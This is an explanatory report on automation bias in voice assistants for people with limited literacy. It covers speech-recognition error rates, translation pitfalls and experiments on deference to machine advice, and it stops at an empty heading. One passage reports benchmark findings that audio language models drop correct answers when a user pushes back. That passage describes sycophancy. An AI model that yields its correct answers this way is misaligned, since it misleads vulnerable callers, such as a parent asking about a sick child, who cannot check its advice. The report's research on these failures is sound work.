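# Over-trust and automation bias in voice assistants for people with limited literacy

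## How voice assistants advise people who read little, and where errors enter

Voice assistants answer spoken questions aloud over a phone line, through an app or from a smart speaker. Developers in South Asia and Africa build them partly for people with limited literacy, who read and write with difficulty or not at all. Many newer assistants run on large language models, which compose a new answer to each question, and some of those answers are wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking it oneself. Few studies have tested it in people who hear advice they could not have read.

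Suppose a mother in north Bihar, in eastern India, phones a health assistant at night because her two-year-old has had a fever for three days and is not drinking. She speaks Maithili and never learned to read. A few seconds after she stops talking, the assistant tells her what to do.

In those few seconds, several programs have run one after another. Speech recognition turned her speech into text. If the language model works best in English, translation software then translated the Maithili into English. The model wrote an answer, the translation software translated it into Maithili, and speech synthesis turned the text into sound. Each program gets only the output of the one before it, so a word lost at the start usually cannot be recovered, and the mother hears only the final output.

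### Turning her speech into text

Researchers score speech recognition by its word error rate. They count the words that the software replaced, dropped or added, and divide by the number of words the speaker said. (The rate can pass 100%, because software can add any number of words that nobody said.)

Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *Voice of India*, tested 14 systems on 536 hours of unscripted phone conversation in 15 Indian languages. Under lenient scoring that accepted any valid spelling, the best system for Hindi got 5% of words wrong and the best for Maithili got about 25% wrong. Averaged across languages, the error rate of Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 13% on the quarter of recordings with the clearest sound to 23% on the quarter with the poorest. The error rate of Amazon's system rose from 10% on stretches of speech longer than five seconds to 19% on those under two. An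 assistant that tries to be careful by asking a follow-up question, such as "How many days?", therefore draws the kind of one-word reply that software recognises worst.

If errors fell on words at random, a twelve-word question would come through intact about 3 times in 100 at a 25% error rate and about 54 times in 100 at a 5% rate. Real errors cluster, so the true odds are somewhat better, and a language model can often work out the meaning of a garbled sentence. Which words go wrong matters more than whether every word is right.

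Some of the best evidence on speech recognition errors comes from farming. In *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts*, Chandrashekar, Singh and Pedapudi (2026) used up to ten systems to transcribe each of 10,934 spoken queries that farmers and extension workers (advisers who visit farms) had sent to Farmer.Chat, an advice service run by the non-profit Digital Green. Some of the most common Hindi errors were harmless, such as *makka* becoming *makai*, since both mean maize. Others changed the meaning. *Gehun* (wheat) became *gaon* (village), and *ekad* (acre) became *ek* (one), which would ruin a question about how much to spray per acre. About 200 times, *dava*, the everyday word for medicine and pesticide, became *dabav* (pressure). About a third of all the errors were in terms that the team had rated as important to farming.

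The error rates on these queries were also far higher than on ordinary phone conversation.

| Language | Best word error rate, phone conversations (Bhogale and colleagues) | Best word error rate, farm queries (Chandrashekar and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 5.0% | 16.2% |
| Odia | 14.0% | 35.1% |
| Telugu | 18.2% | 33.2% |
| Bhojpuri | 18.4% | not tested |
| Maithili | 24.7% | not tested |

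The two columns are not directly comparable, since the farm test used older systems and stricter scoring. The farm recordings also had more background talk, which was their most common fault. When Gemini 2.5 Pro transcribed everybody audible in the Hindi recordings, its error rate was 53.5%. When the researchers kept only the main speaker's words, the rate fell to 18.5%. A mother who phones about a fever while relatives talk in the background gives the software the same problem.

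Speech recognition is no more accurate in large African languages than in Maithili, with some exceptions. *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) tested five models on unscripted speech. The lowest error rates were 7% in Swahili, 25% in Amharic and 27% in both Hausa and Yoruba, each of which has tens of millions of speakers. Sahara-v2, the most accurate model overall, still got 20% of words wrong in sentences that contained a number, as sentences about doses usually do. (All three researchers work at Intron Health, the company that built Sahara-v2.) *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 openly available models on 39 African languages, and the best got about a third of words wrong. For Bambara, the most widely spoken language of Mali, the top system in *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) got 47.5% wrong.

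In Yoruba, the pitch of a syllable can change which word it belongs to, so speech recognition software can get the consonants and vowels nearly perfect and still produce the wrong word. In *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages*, Chen, Adeleke and Downey (2026) found that tones were the hardest feature of the language for the software to get right.

Error rates for a language vary with the recordings and the software. On a different mix of recordings, *SraVaani 1.0* (2026) puts the best Hindi rate near 14%, and its Maithili rates run from 27.5% to 50% depending on the system. The choice of software can matter more than the language. In *WaxalNet* (2026), models that the researchers had adapted to Amharic had error rates of about 25% on spontaneous speech, while OpenAI's widely used Whisper, without adaptation, scored 164% on a separate set of Amharic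 sentences. A service that used Whisper for Amharic would be likely to misunderstand users' questions and answer the wrong ones.

### Translation and the model's answer

Even if the recognition software gets every word of the mother's question right, translation can introduce errors, and errors in short words do the most damage. "He is not drinking" and "he is drinking" differ by one word. Under the World Health Organization's guidelines, inability to drink is one of the danger signs that require sending a sick young child urgently to hospital, so losing the "not" could turn an emergency into a case for rest and fluids. Word error rate counts a lost "not" the same as a lost "please", so this mistake in a twelve-word question gives a rate of about 8%, lower than any system achieved on the Hindi farm queries.

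The language model then writes its answer, which can be sound in general but useless where the caller lives. Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026), who work with the Nigerian organisation HelpMum, give the example of a model that recommends a diagnostic test or a diet that a rural Nigerian family cannot get. They tried to fix this by training Meta's Llama 3.1 further on local material, with one copy trained on questions about pregnancy and newborns and another on questions about vaccination. Two Nigerian physicians then rated the answers without knowing which model had written them. The maternal health model had half as many critical problems as the original, but the vaccination model had nearly three times as many. The team attributed this to the quality of the data. GPT-4o had generated about 89% of the vaccination questions and answers from web pages, whereas a clinician had written about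 a third of the maternal set.

In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Of those they could classify, 52% had met a cultural or linguistic mismatch, such as an unrecognised accent or an answer that relied on Western assumptions. These respondents had enough experience with AI to notice the mismatch, but a first-time caller may not.

A caller can also push the model into error. The mother might add, for example, that her mother-in-law thinks it is only teething, so there is surely no need for the clinic. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift toward whatever the user asserts. *Hearing is Believing?* (Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SYAUDIO, a benchmark that measures sycophancy in models that take in sound directly, without a separate recognition step. The researchers asked a model multiple-choice questions,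 noted which answers were right, and then challenged them with anything from mild doubt to a flat rejection or a wrong suggestion. Their main score is the share of right answers that the model changed.

In one comparison, three families of models answered the same arithmetic and moral questions in four versions, with the question and the user's challenge each either written or spoken. The models abandoned 14% of their correct answers when both were written, about 18% when one was spoken, and 42% when both were spoken. The pattern held in every family, though the starting rates differed widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from under 4% to about 20%, and Qwen2-Audio from 35% to 80%. The models also accepted valid corrections less often when both parts were spoken (23%) than when both were written (31%), so the increase can't be explained simply by greater openness to correction.

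It is uncertain how far this finding applies to a phone line in Bihar, because the questions were multiple-choice, most of the speech was synthetic, and Google has since released newer Gemini models. The finding also applies only to models that process sound directly. Where a separate program transcribes the caller first, the language model gets plain text, so the all-text figure is probably the better guide. Developers have good reason to drop the transcript, since that removes one step where words can be lost, but this evidence suggests that the resulting assistant may be easier to sway.

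### What comes back down the line

Written answers often contain text that can be read aloud in more than one way, such as "1/2", "2–3 times" or "5 ml". A speech synthesis program has to choose one reading, and if it reads "1/2 tablet" as "one two tablet", it changes the dose. Abbreviations can cause similar errors. When HelpMum's team generated its vaccination data, it told GPT-4o to write "oral polio vaccine" instead of "OPV" for clarity, which would also help a speech synthesiser.

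The mother then has to hear the answer correctly, perhaps over a poor line while holding a crying child. If she mistakes "every six hours" for "six times", the child gets the wrong dose even though every program in the chain has worked. If a program has failed, she cannot tell from the sound of the answer, because the synthesiser reads a reply to the wrong question as smoothly as a reply to the right one. Some apps display the transcribed question, so a reader could spot "village" in place of "wheat", but she cannot read it.

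Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, sorts these failures by where they open up: between what patients say and what the system interprets, and between what it tells them and what they understand and do. Hussein, an engineer at SIMAD University in Somalia, argues that developers should test the whole chain for each intended use. The proposed tests fall into six areas:

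- recognition of the words that matter clinically
- preservation of the patient's meaning
- fit with local clinical practice
- detection of danger, with a human the system can realistically hand over to
- whether listeners understand the answer and can act on it
- governance across all of these

The most useful idea in Hussein's framework is that good overall performance should not make up for some failures. In the worked case, a hypothetical Somali-language service that follows up patients after surgery does well overall but misses one warning sign, and that miss alone could block its release. This is a sensible way to handle errors such as a dropped "not". Hussein says the framework is an untested proposal, and nobody has yet shown that services that pass its tests harm fewer patients.

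### Which services exist, and who calls them

Farmer.Chat is one working service that takes spoken questions. Another Indian project, Krishi Sathi, accepts speech and replies in speech, in Hindi and English. Vijayvargia, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) describe in *Intent Aware Context Retrieval for Multi-Turn Agricultural Question Answering* how it asks the farmer for details such as the state, season and seed variety before it searches a database and composes an answer. They built its specialist knowledge around grapes and onions.

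HelpMum runs WhatsApp chatbots for Nigerian mothers and for questions about vaccines, but its team tested only written answers. *As AI reaches rural India* (2026), from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, describes AI tools that health workers use for tuberculosis screening and newborn monitoring, which puts a person between the software and the family.

Voice assistants differ from recorded-message services, such as India's Kilkari, which phones pregnant women and new mothers with health advice. These services play fixed messages on a schedule or at the press of a key. They have no speech recognition step to get wrong, and a clinician can approve every word before anyone hears it, but they cannot answer a mother's question about a fever. Trials of recorded services show how people respond to vetted messages, so they give only indirect evidence about answers that a program composes on request.

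The alternative to a voice assistant is often a phone hotline, which can also make mistakes. India's government has run the Kisan Call Centres, a free phone line staffed by people, since 2004. Vijayvargia and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Grover and colleagues in which 57% of farmers said the advice had solved their problem. In the same study, the share of calls answered effectively ranged from 46% in Gujarat to 94% in Punjab.

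UNESCO, the UN's education agency, put the number of adults and young people without basic literacy skills at 739 million in 2024. Six in ten of them live in sub-Saharan Africa or in Central and Southern Asia, according to UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*. Nearly two-thirds, about 466 million, are women, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima (2026). Light of Truth's *International Literacy Day* (2025) gives UNESCO's adult literacy rates as 69% for sub-Saharan Africa and 77% for Central and Southern Asia.

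These numbers probably understate how many people would rather listen than read. Our World in Data's *Literacy rates* (2026) explains that the underlying indicator is the share of people who report that they can read and write a simple sentence about their daily life. Someone who can do that may still struggle with a paragraph on when to take a child to hospital. A woman who reads Odia well but not Hindi or English also has limited literacy when a service writes only in those two languages.

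Limited literacy is easy to confuse with poor health knowledge or little experience with technology. Ajibade and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bello and colleagues in which over 40% of Nigerian mothers had a low understanding of maternal health. But plenty of people who read well could not list the danger signs in a feverish child, and a grandmother who has raised eight children may know them without being able to read. Krishi Sathi is intended for people with "low literacy or limited digital skills", and the two often go together, but a trader who cannot read may have used a phone every day for fifteen years. Health knowledge and experience with technology could both affect how a person treats a machine's advice, because knowledge gives them something to check the advice against and experience with machines includes experience of their mistakes. A study that compares people by schooling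 alone cannot separate the effects of literacy, health knowledge and experience with technology.

The mother in Bihar now has an answer, and it may be wrong. What happens next depends on her and on whether hearing advice, instead of reading it, makes people more likely to defer to it or less able to check it.

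## Automation bias: how people come to follow wrong machine advice

The mother in Bihar can make two kinds of error. If the assistant recommends twice the correct dose and she gives it, she makes a commission error, which means acting on wrong machine advice. If the assistant talks only about bringing the fever down and never mentions that a child who cannot drink needs a hospital, she may stay at home. That is an omission error, which means missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Omission errors are hard to spot because the assistant may have said nothing false.

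Automation bias covers both errors. Researchers first described it in aviation, where pilots work alongside machines that are nearly always right.

### The flight simulator experiments

*Automation*, Linda Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that much later work builds on. Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, published the experiment in 1999 with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Each of 80 students, alone at a computer, flew a simple simulated aircraft through eight trials of about eight minutes. Most of their attention went to keeping a marker on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone.

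Half of the students had only the map and the gauges. The other half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. Skitka warned them that the aid could make mistakes and that the map and gauges never did.

The trials contained 100 events, and the correct information was always on the same screen as the aid. On six events the aid gave no prompt, and students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

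Even so, the aid improved the students' overall performance. Those who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who did not. Any evaluation of a voice assistant has to consider the same tradeoff, in which people do better on average but worse when the machine fails.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the result as a warning about modern cockpits. The participants were students earning course credit, with nothing at stake, but Skitka reports that pilots also showed the bias in a companion simulator study at NASA.

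In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka tried several ways to reduce the errors. Some students flew with a co-pilot who shared the monitoring while working through multiplication problems. Some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, and some heard in training that they must check each one. None of these measures made a detectable difference. Teaching students about automation bias itself cut commission errors from 3.84 of six under the usual training to 2.59, but did not reduce omission errors. The result for pairs suggests that a relative listening in on the mother's call might not protect her much, though a relative who has looked after sick children brings knowledge that the co-pilots lacked.

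### The same errors in medicine

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and concluded that the bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions do not reliably prevent it. Their explanation centres on attention: people doing several things at once shift their attention away from whatever the machine seems to be handling.

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the evidence and found automation bias even when people were doing a single task, typically a diagnostic one where checking the machine's answer was complicated. They also criticized the evidence because few of the studies had tested the bias statistically against a control group. The single-task finding matters for a mother asking one question about her sick child, because explanations based on multitasking, as in flying an aircraft,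 might not apply to her.

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 studies in 2012, many of them about software that advises clinicians. When they pooled the comparable experiments, they found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. The evidence on whether experience protects people was mixed. As PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* summarises it, clinicians who are confident in their own decisions rely less on the software, but long familiarity with a technology can lead them to doubt their own instincts.

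A study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, 27 radiologists rated 50 scans with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem reliable, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

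The gap overstates the harm, because correct suggestions will have raised the higher figure, and radiologists working alone might have scored somewhere in between. Still, most of these specialists misrated most of the wrongly labelled scans, even with the scans in front of them.

### Why people defer

Researchers have proposed three main causes. The simplest is that checking takes effort. A person who has a ready answer looks for less information and thinks less about what is already available, according to *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, citing Skitka's work. Consistent with this, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that people who check more, for example by looking up a drug reference, make fewer commission errors.

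Acting on a machine's answer without checking it can be sensible if the machine is right nine times in ten and checking means losing a day's wages and paying bus fare to the clinic. It is unfair to call this laziness. But the person also skips the check the one time in ten that the answer is wrong.

Effort cannot fully explain automation bias, however. The same article describes a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people open the information that would show the machine is wrong and still follow its advice. Some may have stopped thinking about what they were looking at, while others may have understood it but given it less weight than the machine's advice.

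If people treat the machine as an authority that knows more than they do, we would expect them to give its advice more weight. Skitka found some support for this in a questionnaire that students filled in after flying. Those who believed the aid made them more accurate also tended to follow more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match).

The third proposed cause is that people hand over responsibility to the machine. People often try less hard in a group. In a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski, people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. People may treat a machine as one more member of the group. Students who said that the aid let them offload responsibility tended to follow more wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66.

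These correlations come from 39 students who answered questions after the task. A student who had just followed a faulty aid might well say that the job was the aid's responsibility, so handing responsibility to the aid could be an excuse for the errors rather than their cause.

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" is misleading because it covers errors with different causes. Developers who assume a single cause tend to offer training, which does not address all of them. For example, a mother who follows a wrong answer because she thinks the machine is a doctor needs different help from one who doubts the answer but follows it because she lives thirty kilometres from anyone she could ask.

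Automation bias persists when the machine becomes more accurate, and may grow stronger. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that highly accurate automation is known to increase the bias, leaving people less able to catch an error when one occurs. Someone whose voice assistant has been right about fever, rashes and vaccination dates for a year has some reason to trust it, and will extend that trust to its first bad answer on dehydration.

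### Experiments with language models

The classic experiments used alarms and labels, whereas language models give advice in fluent sentences. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that such language conveys more confidence than the answer deserves, but the review found no study that had directly tested whether this worsens automation bias.

There is now good evidence that automation bias occurs with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial run in Pakistan in summer 2025. Physicians with training in AI each worked through six diagnostic cases and were free to consult the model or ignore it. One group could see error-free suggestions, and the other could see suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, average accuracy was 84.9%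 with the error-free suggestions and 73.3% with the flawed ones. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by about 23 percentage points on the other three.

Wrong advice can also leave people worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to decide correctly, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were without AI.

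*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested the common argument that people can guard against wrong machine advice by looking things up. The 199 participants answered six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen and a web search button below. Three of the chatbot's answers were wrong but believable. One was that Asian elephants were the first non-primate animals to show that they recognised themselves in a mirror, when the right answer was bottlenose dolphins. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

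Checking was mostly a habit. Eighty-two people visited ordinary websites on all six questions, and 63 never visited one. Whether the chatbot was right or wrong on a question made no detectable difference to whether people checked its answer. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check answers elsewhere. One participant wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it".

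Visiting more ordinary websites did not make people more accurate either. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's answer, which everybody saw first, anchored their judgment, and that people stopped searching once they found one page that agreed with it. Trust in the chatbot made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. People who knew more about how chatbots work did better when the chatbot was wrong, even though they checked its answers no more often than others.

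Some people also relied on the chatbot too little. Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot tended to reject its answer, even when the answer was right.

The experiment also gave half the participants a neutral chatbot and the other half a warm one, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis and emotional words. The warm version roughly doubled the odds that a person would agree with a wrong answer, though the margin of error was wide. Only seven people mentioned warmth when they explained how they had decided. This matters for spoken advice because a synthetic voice can also sound warm or neutral.

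Nobody in the study answered the questions without a chatbot, and the wrong answers also turn up in search results, so some people might have chosen them anyway. Most of the people invited dropped out when they learned they had to install tracking software, and two-thirds of those who stayed had a university degree.

Perhaps people would judge advice better if the machine showed more of its reasoning. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this with 240 people in Germany and Austria who had experience of buying or assessing used cars. Each person looked at 16 listings and decided whether the price was reasonable or too high, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. ("Modalities" here means the types of evidence the AI used, which were photographs and specifications. Everyone read the advice on a screen.)

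One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. The group with the most detail also saw the AI's verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone, with a short explanation for each.

| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice overridden | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Correct final decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

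The extra detail made people agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Their decisions improved only because the AI was right more often than they were. Someone who followed its advice on every car would have scored 75%, more than any of the groups did.

The fall in overriding is less certain than the rise in following. Across all four groups, it was small enough that it could be due to chance (p = 0.218). Mishra and colleagues also compared everyone who saw separate verdicts with everyone who did not. The overriding rate was 35.8% for those who saw them and 41.9% for those who did not, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

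Most of the change came from cars where the photograph verdict and the specification verdict agreed. For those cars, showing both verdicts raised the share of right advice followed from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut the share of wrong advice overridden from 37.5% to 25.0%. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its verdicts agreed, so agreement was no sign that the advice was right. Both verdicts came from the same model and could share the same mistakes. When the verdicts conflicted, showing the conflict made no difference. A voice assistant that told a farmer that two of its sources agreed might also be more persuasive without being more likely to be right.

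### How to measure it

In the used-car study, accuracy went up while people became no better at spotting errors. Accuracy alone does not show this, so researchers need at least two figures: over-reliance, the share of wrong advice that people follow, and under-reliance, the share of right advice that they do not follow. In the group that saw only the overall verdict, over-reliance was 56.2% and under-reliance was 32.2%.

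A change in these figures can mean that people have become more willing to accept advice in general, or that they have become better or worse at telling right advice from wrong. Discrimination is the ability to tell them apart, and a measure called d′ (pronounced "d-prime") separates it from general willingness:

d′ = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who follows wrong advice as often as right advice has a d′ of 0, however trusting or suspicious they are. Someone who follows 84% of right advice and 16% of wrong advice has a d′ of about 2. The measure assumes that how convincing an answer seems varies along a bell curve, with the same spread for right and wrong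 answers, and that people accept any answer above some threshold.

For the used-car study, d′ works out at about 0.31 with the overall verdict alone and 0.38 with the extra detail. Both values are low and close together.

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. One group reads the answers and another hears them.

| | Readers | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed, of 900 | 630 (70%) | 720 (80%) |
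| Wrong answers followed, of 100 | 40 (40%) | 55 (55%) |
| Under-reliance | 30% | 20% |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 55% |
| d′ | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Over-reliance rises from 40% among readers to 55% among listeners, but d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, barely changes. If listeners had exactly the same d′ as readers and followed 80% of right answers, they would follow about 53% of wrong ones. Nearly all of the increase therefore comes from a greater willingness to accept answers rather than a poorer ability to detect errors.

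Whether the listeners are better off depends on what the answers are about. They make 90 more good decisions than the readers and 15 more bad ones, so speech does net harm only if following a wrong answer does more than six times as much harm as following a right one does good. That is probably not true of advice on when to sow maize. It easily could be true for the mother in Bihar, if a right answer saves her an unnecessary trip and a wrong one keeps a dehydrated child at home.

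The break-even figure also depends heavily on how often the assistant is wrong. If the shares stay the same but 300 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, listeners make 70 more good decisions and 45 more bad ones, so the gain disappears if a wrong answer does about 1.6 times as much harm as a right one does good. With 400 wrong answers, listeners make 60 more good decisions and 60 more bad ones. Assistants will give more wrong answers in languages that their speech recognition software transcribes poorly, so the same willingness to accept answers will do more damage there.

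In practice, these shares would not stay fixed. If people follow a more accurate machine more readily, halving its wrong answers would not halve the bad decisions. With 50 wrong answers and listeners who now follow 70% of them, bad decisions would fall only from 55 to 35.

Even together, these measures count only advice that a person received, so they miss omission errors unless researchers also record advice the machine should have given but did not. A person who follows the machine's advice may also have intended to do the same thing anyway. To account for this, researchers can ask for a decision before and after the advice, or include a group that gets no advice.

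### Trust, ratings and behaviour

Over-trust, which means believing that a system is more reliable than it is, sounds like the obvious explanation for over-reliance. But the flight simulator students did not over-trust their aid. It gave correct instructions 94% of the time, and on average they thought it did so 82% of the time. They underestimated it, and they still followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. (Within the group, those who thought that it made more mistakes did follow fewer of the wrong instructions, so belief and behaviour were not unrelated.)

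People's reports of their own trust can differ even more from what they do. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible answers from language models. Of those who used such models, 49% said these errors had not changed their trust, 20% said it had fallen a little and 31% said it had fallen a lot. Some said they relied on the model for everyday questions but doubted it on important ones. That would be sensible, but the researchers did not observe whether anyone did so. They also define overtrust as relying on a system beyond its reliability, which combines an attitude with an action and makes it harder to notice when the two differ.

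Ratings of a single message, such as how believable it seemed, are an even less direct measure of behaviour. A woman might rate a spoken answer as highly believable and then ask her sister, who tells her to go to the clinic. Another might doubt the same answer but follow it because it is two in the morning and she has nobody else to ask. Ratings alone would make the first woman seem more at risk, although the second acts on the wrong advice.

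## Why hearing an answer can make it more believable

Experiments that compare spoken with written answers mostly measure how believable people rate them. In several, listeners rated the same words as slightly more believable than readers did, especially when the words were wrong. Other experiments found no difference or a preference for text. Psychologists have offered several explanations of how a voice might add credibility, but the explanations differ on which voices would do so.

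### From voice to belief

People treat a talking machine partly as they would treat a person. From the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University showed that people apply social rules to computers without meaning to. In a 1999 experiment, people rated a computer's performance more favourably when they gave the rating on that computer than on a different one, as if to be polite. One rule of conversation, which the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quality, is that speakers try to say what is true. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* that people extend this expectation to machines that converse. If so, the mother in Bihar would give a voice assistant the same benefit of the doubt as she would give a neighbour.

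Shelly Chaiken and Alice Eagly proposed in 1983 that a voice shifts attention from the message to the speaker. Listeners can infer a stranger's gender, age and mood from the voice alone, as *Robot Voices in Daily Life* explains, and print conveys none of this. In Chaiken and Eagly's experiments, the speaker's likeability affected people who heard or watched a message more than people who read it. On this account, a voice can also reduce belief, because a dislikeable speaker is more persuasive in writing. In 1976 they had found that difficult messages were more persuasive in writing, apparently because readers understood them better. Instructions for mixing a rehydration solution might be difficult in this sense.

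Juliana Schroeder and Nicholas Epley argued that speech conveys a thinking mind. In experiments published in 2015, people who heard a job candidate's pitch judged the candidate more intelligent and thoughtful than did people who read the same words, and adding video made little difference. In 2016, Schroeder and Epley reported that people were more likely to believe a human had written a script when they heard it than when they read it. The effect disappeared when the speaker removed the natural changes of pace and intonation.

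This account predicts that flat, robotic speech adds little credibility and lifelike speech adds more. Participants in *Talking body* rated a newer AI voice as more human-like than older synthetic speech, so the risk may grow as speech synthesis improves. People do not need to think a machine has feelings to find it credible. According to *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, people readily credit machines with the ability to plan and act, which is what they want from an adviser, but not with the ability to feel.

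Most experiments on voice assistants start from the explanation in S. Shyam Sundar's 2008 MAIN model, named for modality, agency, interactivity and navigability. Each of these four features of digital media can trigger a mental shortcut about credibility. Under the "realism heuristic", people trust a format more when it seems closer to real life, as speech does. Under the "distraction heuristic", a novel or rich format takes up attention that people would otherwise use to judge the content. Both shortcuts would work with almost any voice, whether or not people like it.

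### The same answers, read and heard

Gaiser and Utz (2024), in *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, tested the MAIN model in two online experiments with 399 and 398 adults in Germany. They told participants that the results came from either a new search engine or a new smart speaker, both called Yoursearch. Each participant got six answers on health, general facts and what to do in particular situations. The search engine group read each answer as a single search result, while the smart speaker group heard the same text in the voice of Amazon's Alexa.

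Half of the answers were accurate and half contained false information. For example, participants got correct advice on stopping a nosebleed and false advice to feed a wolf if they met one. Some answers named a reputable source, such as an official authority, some named a weak one, such as a lifestyle magazine, and some named none. After each answer, participants rated on a seven-point scale how well the words "authentic", "believable" and "accurate" described it.

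Listeners gave higher average ratings than readers in the first experiment (5.66 against 5.44) and the second (5.75 against 5.54). Both effects are small (d = 0.26 and d = 0.25, where d is the gap between two groups in standard deviations, a different measure from d′). A randomly chosen listener would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the voice made no difference.

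Most of the extra credibility went to the false answers.

| Estimated credibility (1 to 7) | Read | Heard |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, accurate answers | 5.73 | 5.85 |
| Experiment 1, false answers | 5.16 | 5.49 |
| Drop for false answers | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Experiment 2, accurate answers | 5.75 | 5.86 |
| Experiment 2, false answers | 5.25 | 5.55 |
| Drop for false answers | 0.50 | 0.31 |

These figures come from the researchers' statistical models, which account for each person having rated several answers. The raw averages are slightly different, with a drop of 0.63 for readers and 0.31 for listeners in the first experiment, and 0.60 and 0.38 in the second. In both sets of figures, listeners marked false answers down less than readers did. The difference between readers and listeners on accurate answers was small enough to be due to chance.

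If people acted on any answer they rated above 5, and ratings followed a bell curve, readers would act on about 54% of false answers and listeners on about 65%, based on the raw averages from the first experiment. Both groups would act on about 79% of accurate answers. The d′ would be about 0.7 for readers and 0.4 for listeners. This would be worse than a general increase in willingness to accept advice, because listeners would follow more false answers without following more accurate ones.

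The calculation is only an illustration, since Gaiser and Utz did not ask anyone to act on an answer. The seven-point scale could also exaggerate the pattern, because ratings of accurate answers were already close to the top and the voice had less room to raise them. Readers were not very good at this task either, since they rated false answers above 5 out of 7.

The first experiment suggests that listeners fail to notice when an answer has no source. Readers gave answers with a reputable source an average rating of 5.65, those with a weak source 5.30 and those with none 5.37, so they marked down a missing source almost as much as a weak one. Listeners gave 5.80, 5.40 and 5.79. They marked down answers with a weak source but rated those with no source about as highly as those with a reputable one.

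In the second experiment, listeners again rated answers with no source (5.91) about as highly as answers with a reputable one (5.81). Readers' raw averages were also almost the same in both cases, although the statistical model estimated that their ratings were 0.19 lower without a source. The test of whether sources affected readers and listeners differently was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). The evidence that listeners overlook a missing source is therefore stronger than the evidence that readers notice it. Gaiser and Utz cite a 2021 audit by Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos, which found that most of Alexa's responses to news questions had no identifiable source.

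In Gaiser and Utz's first experiment, the gap between ratings of accurate and false answers was larger among people who cared less about the topic. The researchers had predicted that people who cared more would judge accuracy more strictly. They suggest that those people may have skimmed because they thought they already knew the answer. The finding gives little guidance about a mother with a sick child, who cares a great deal but whose situation is very different from rating trivia online.

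People's opinions of the two products could explain some of the effect, because one group believed it was judging a smart speaker and the other a search engine. In the first experiment, participants rated the smart speaker itself as more credible than the search engine (d = 0.31), but in the second the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06).

### Sound or conversation

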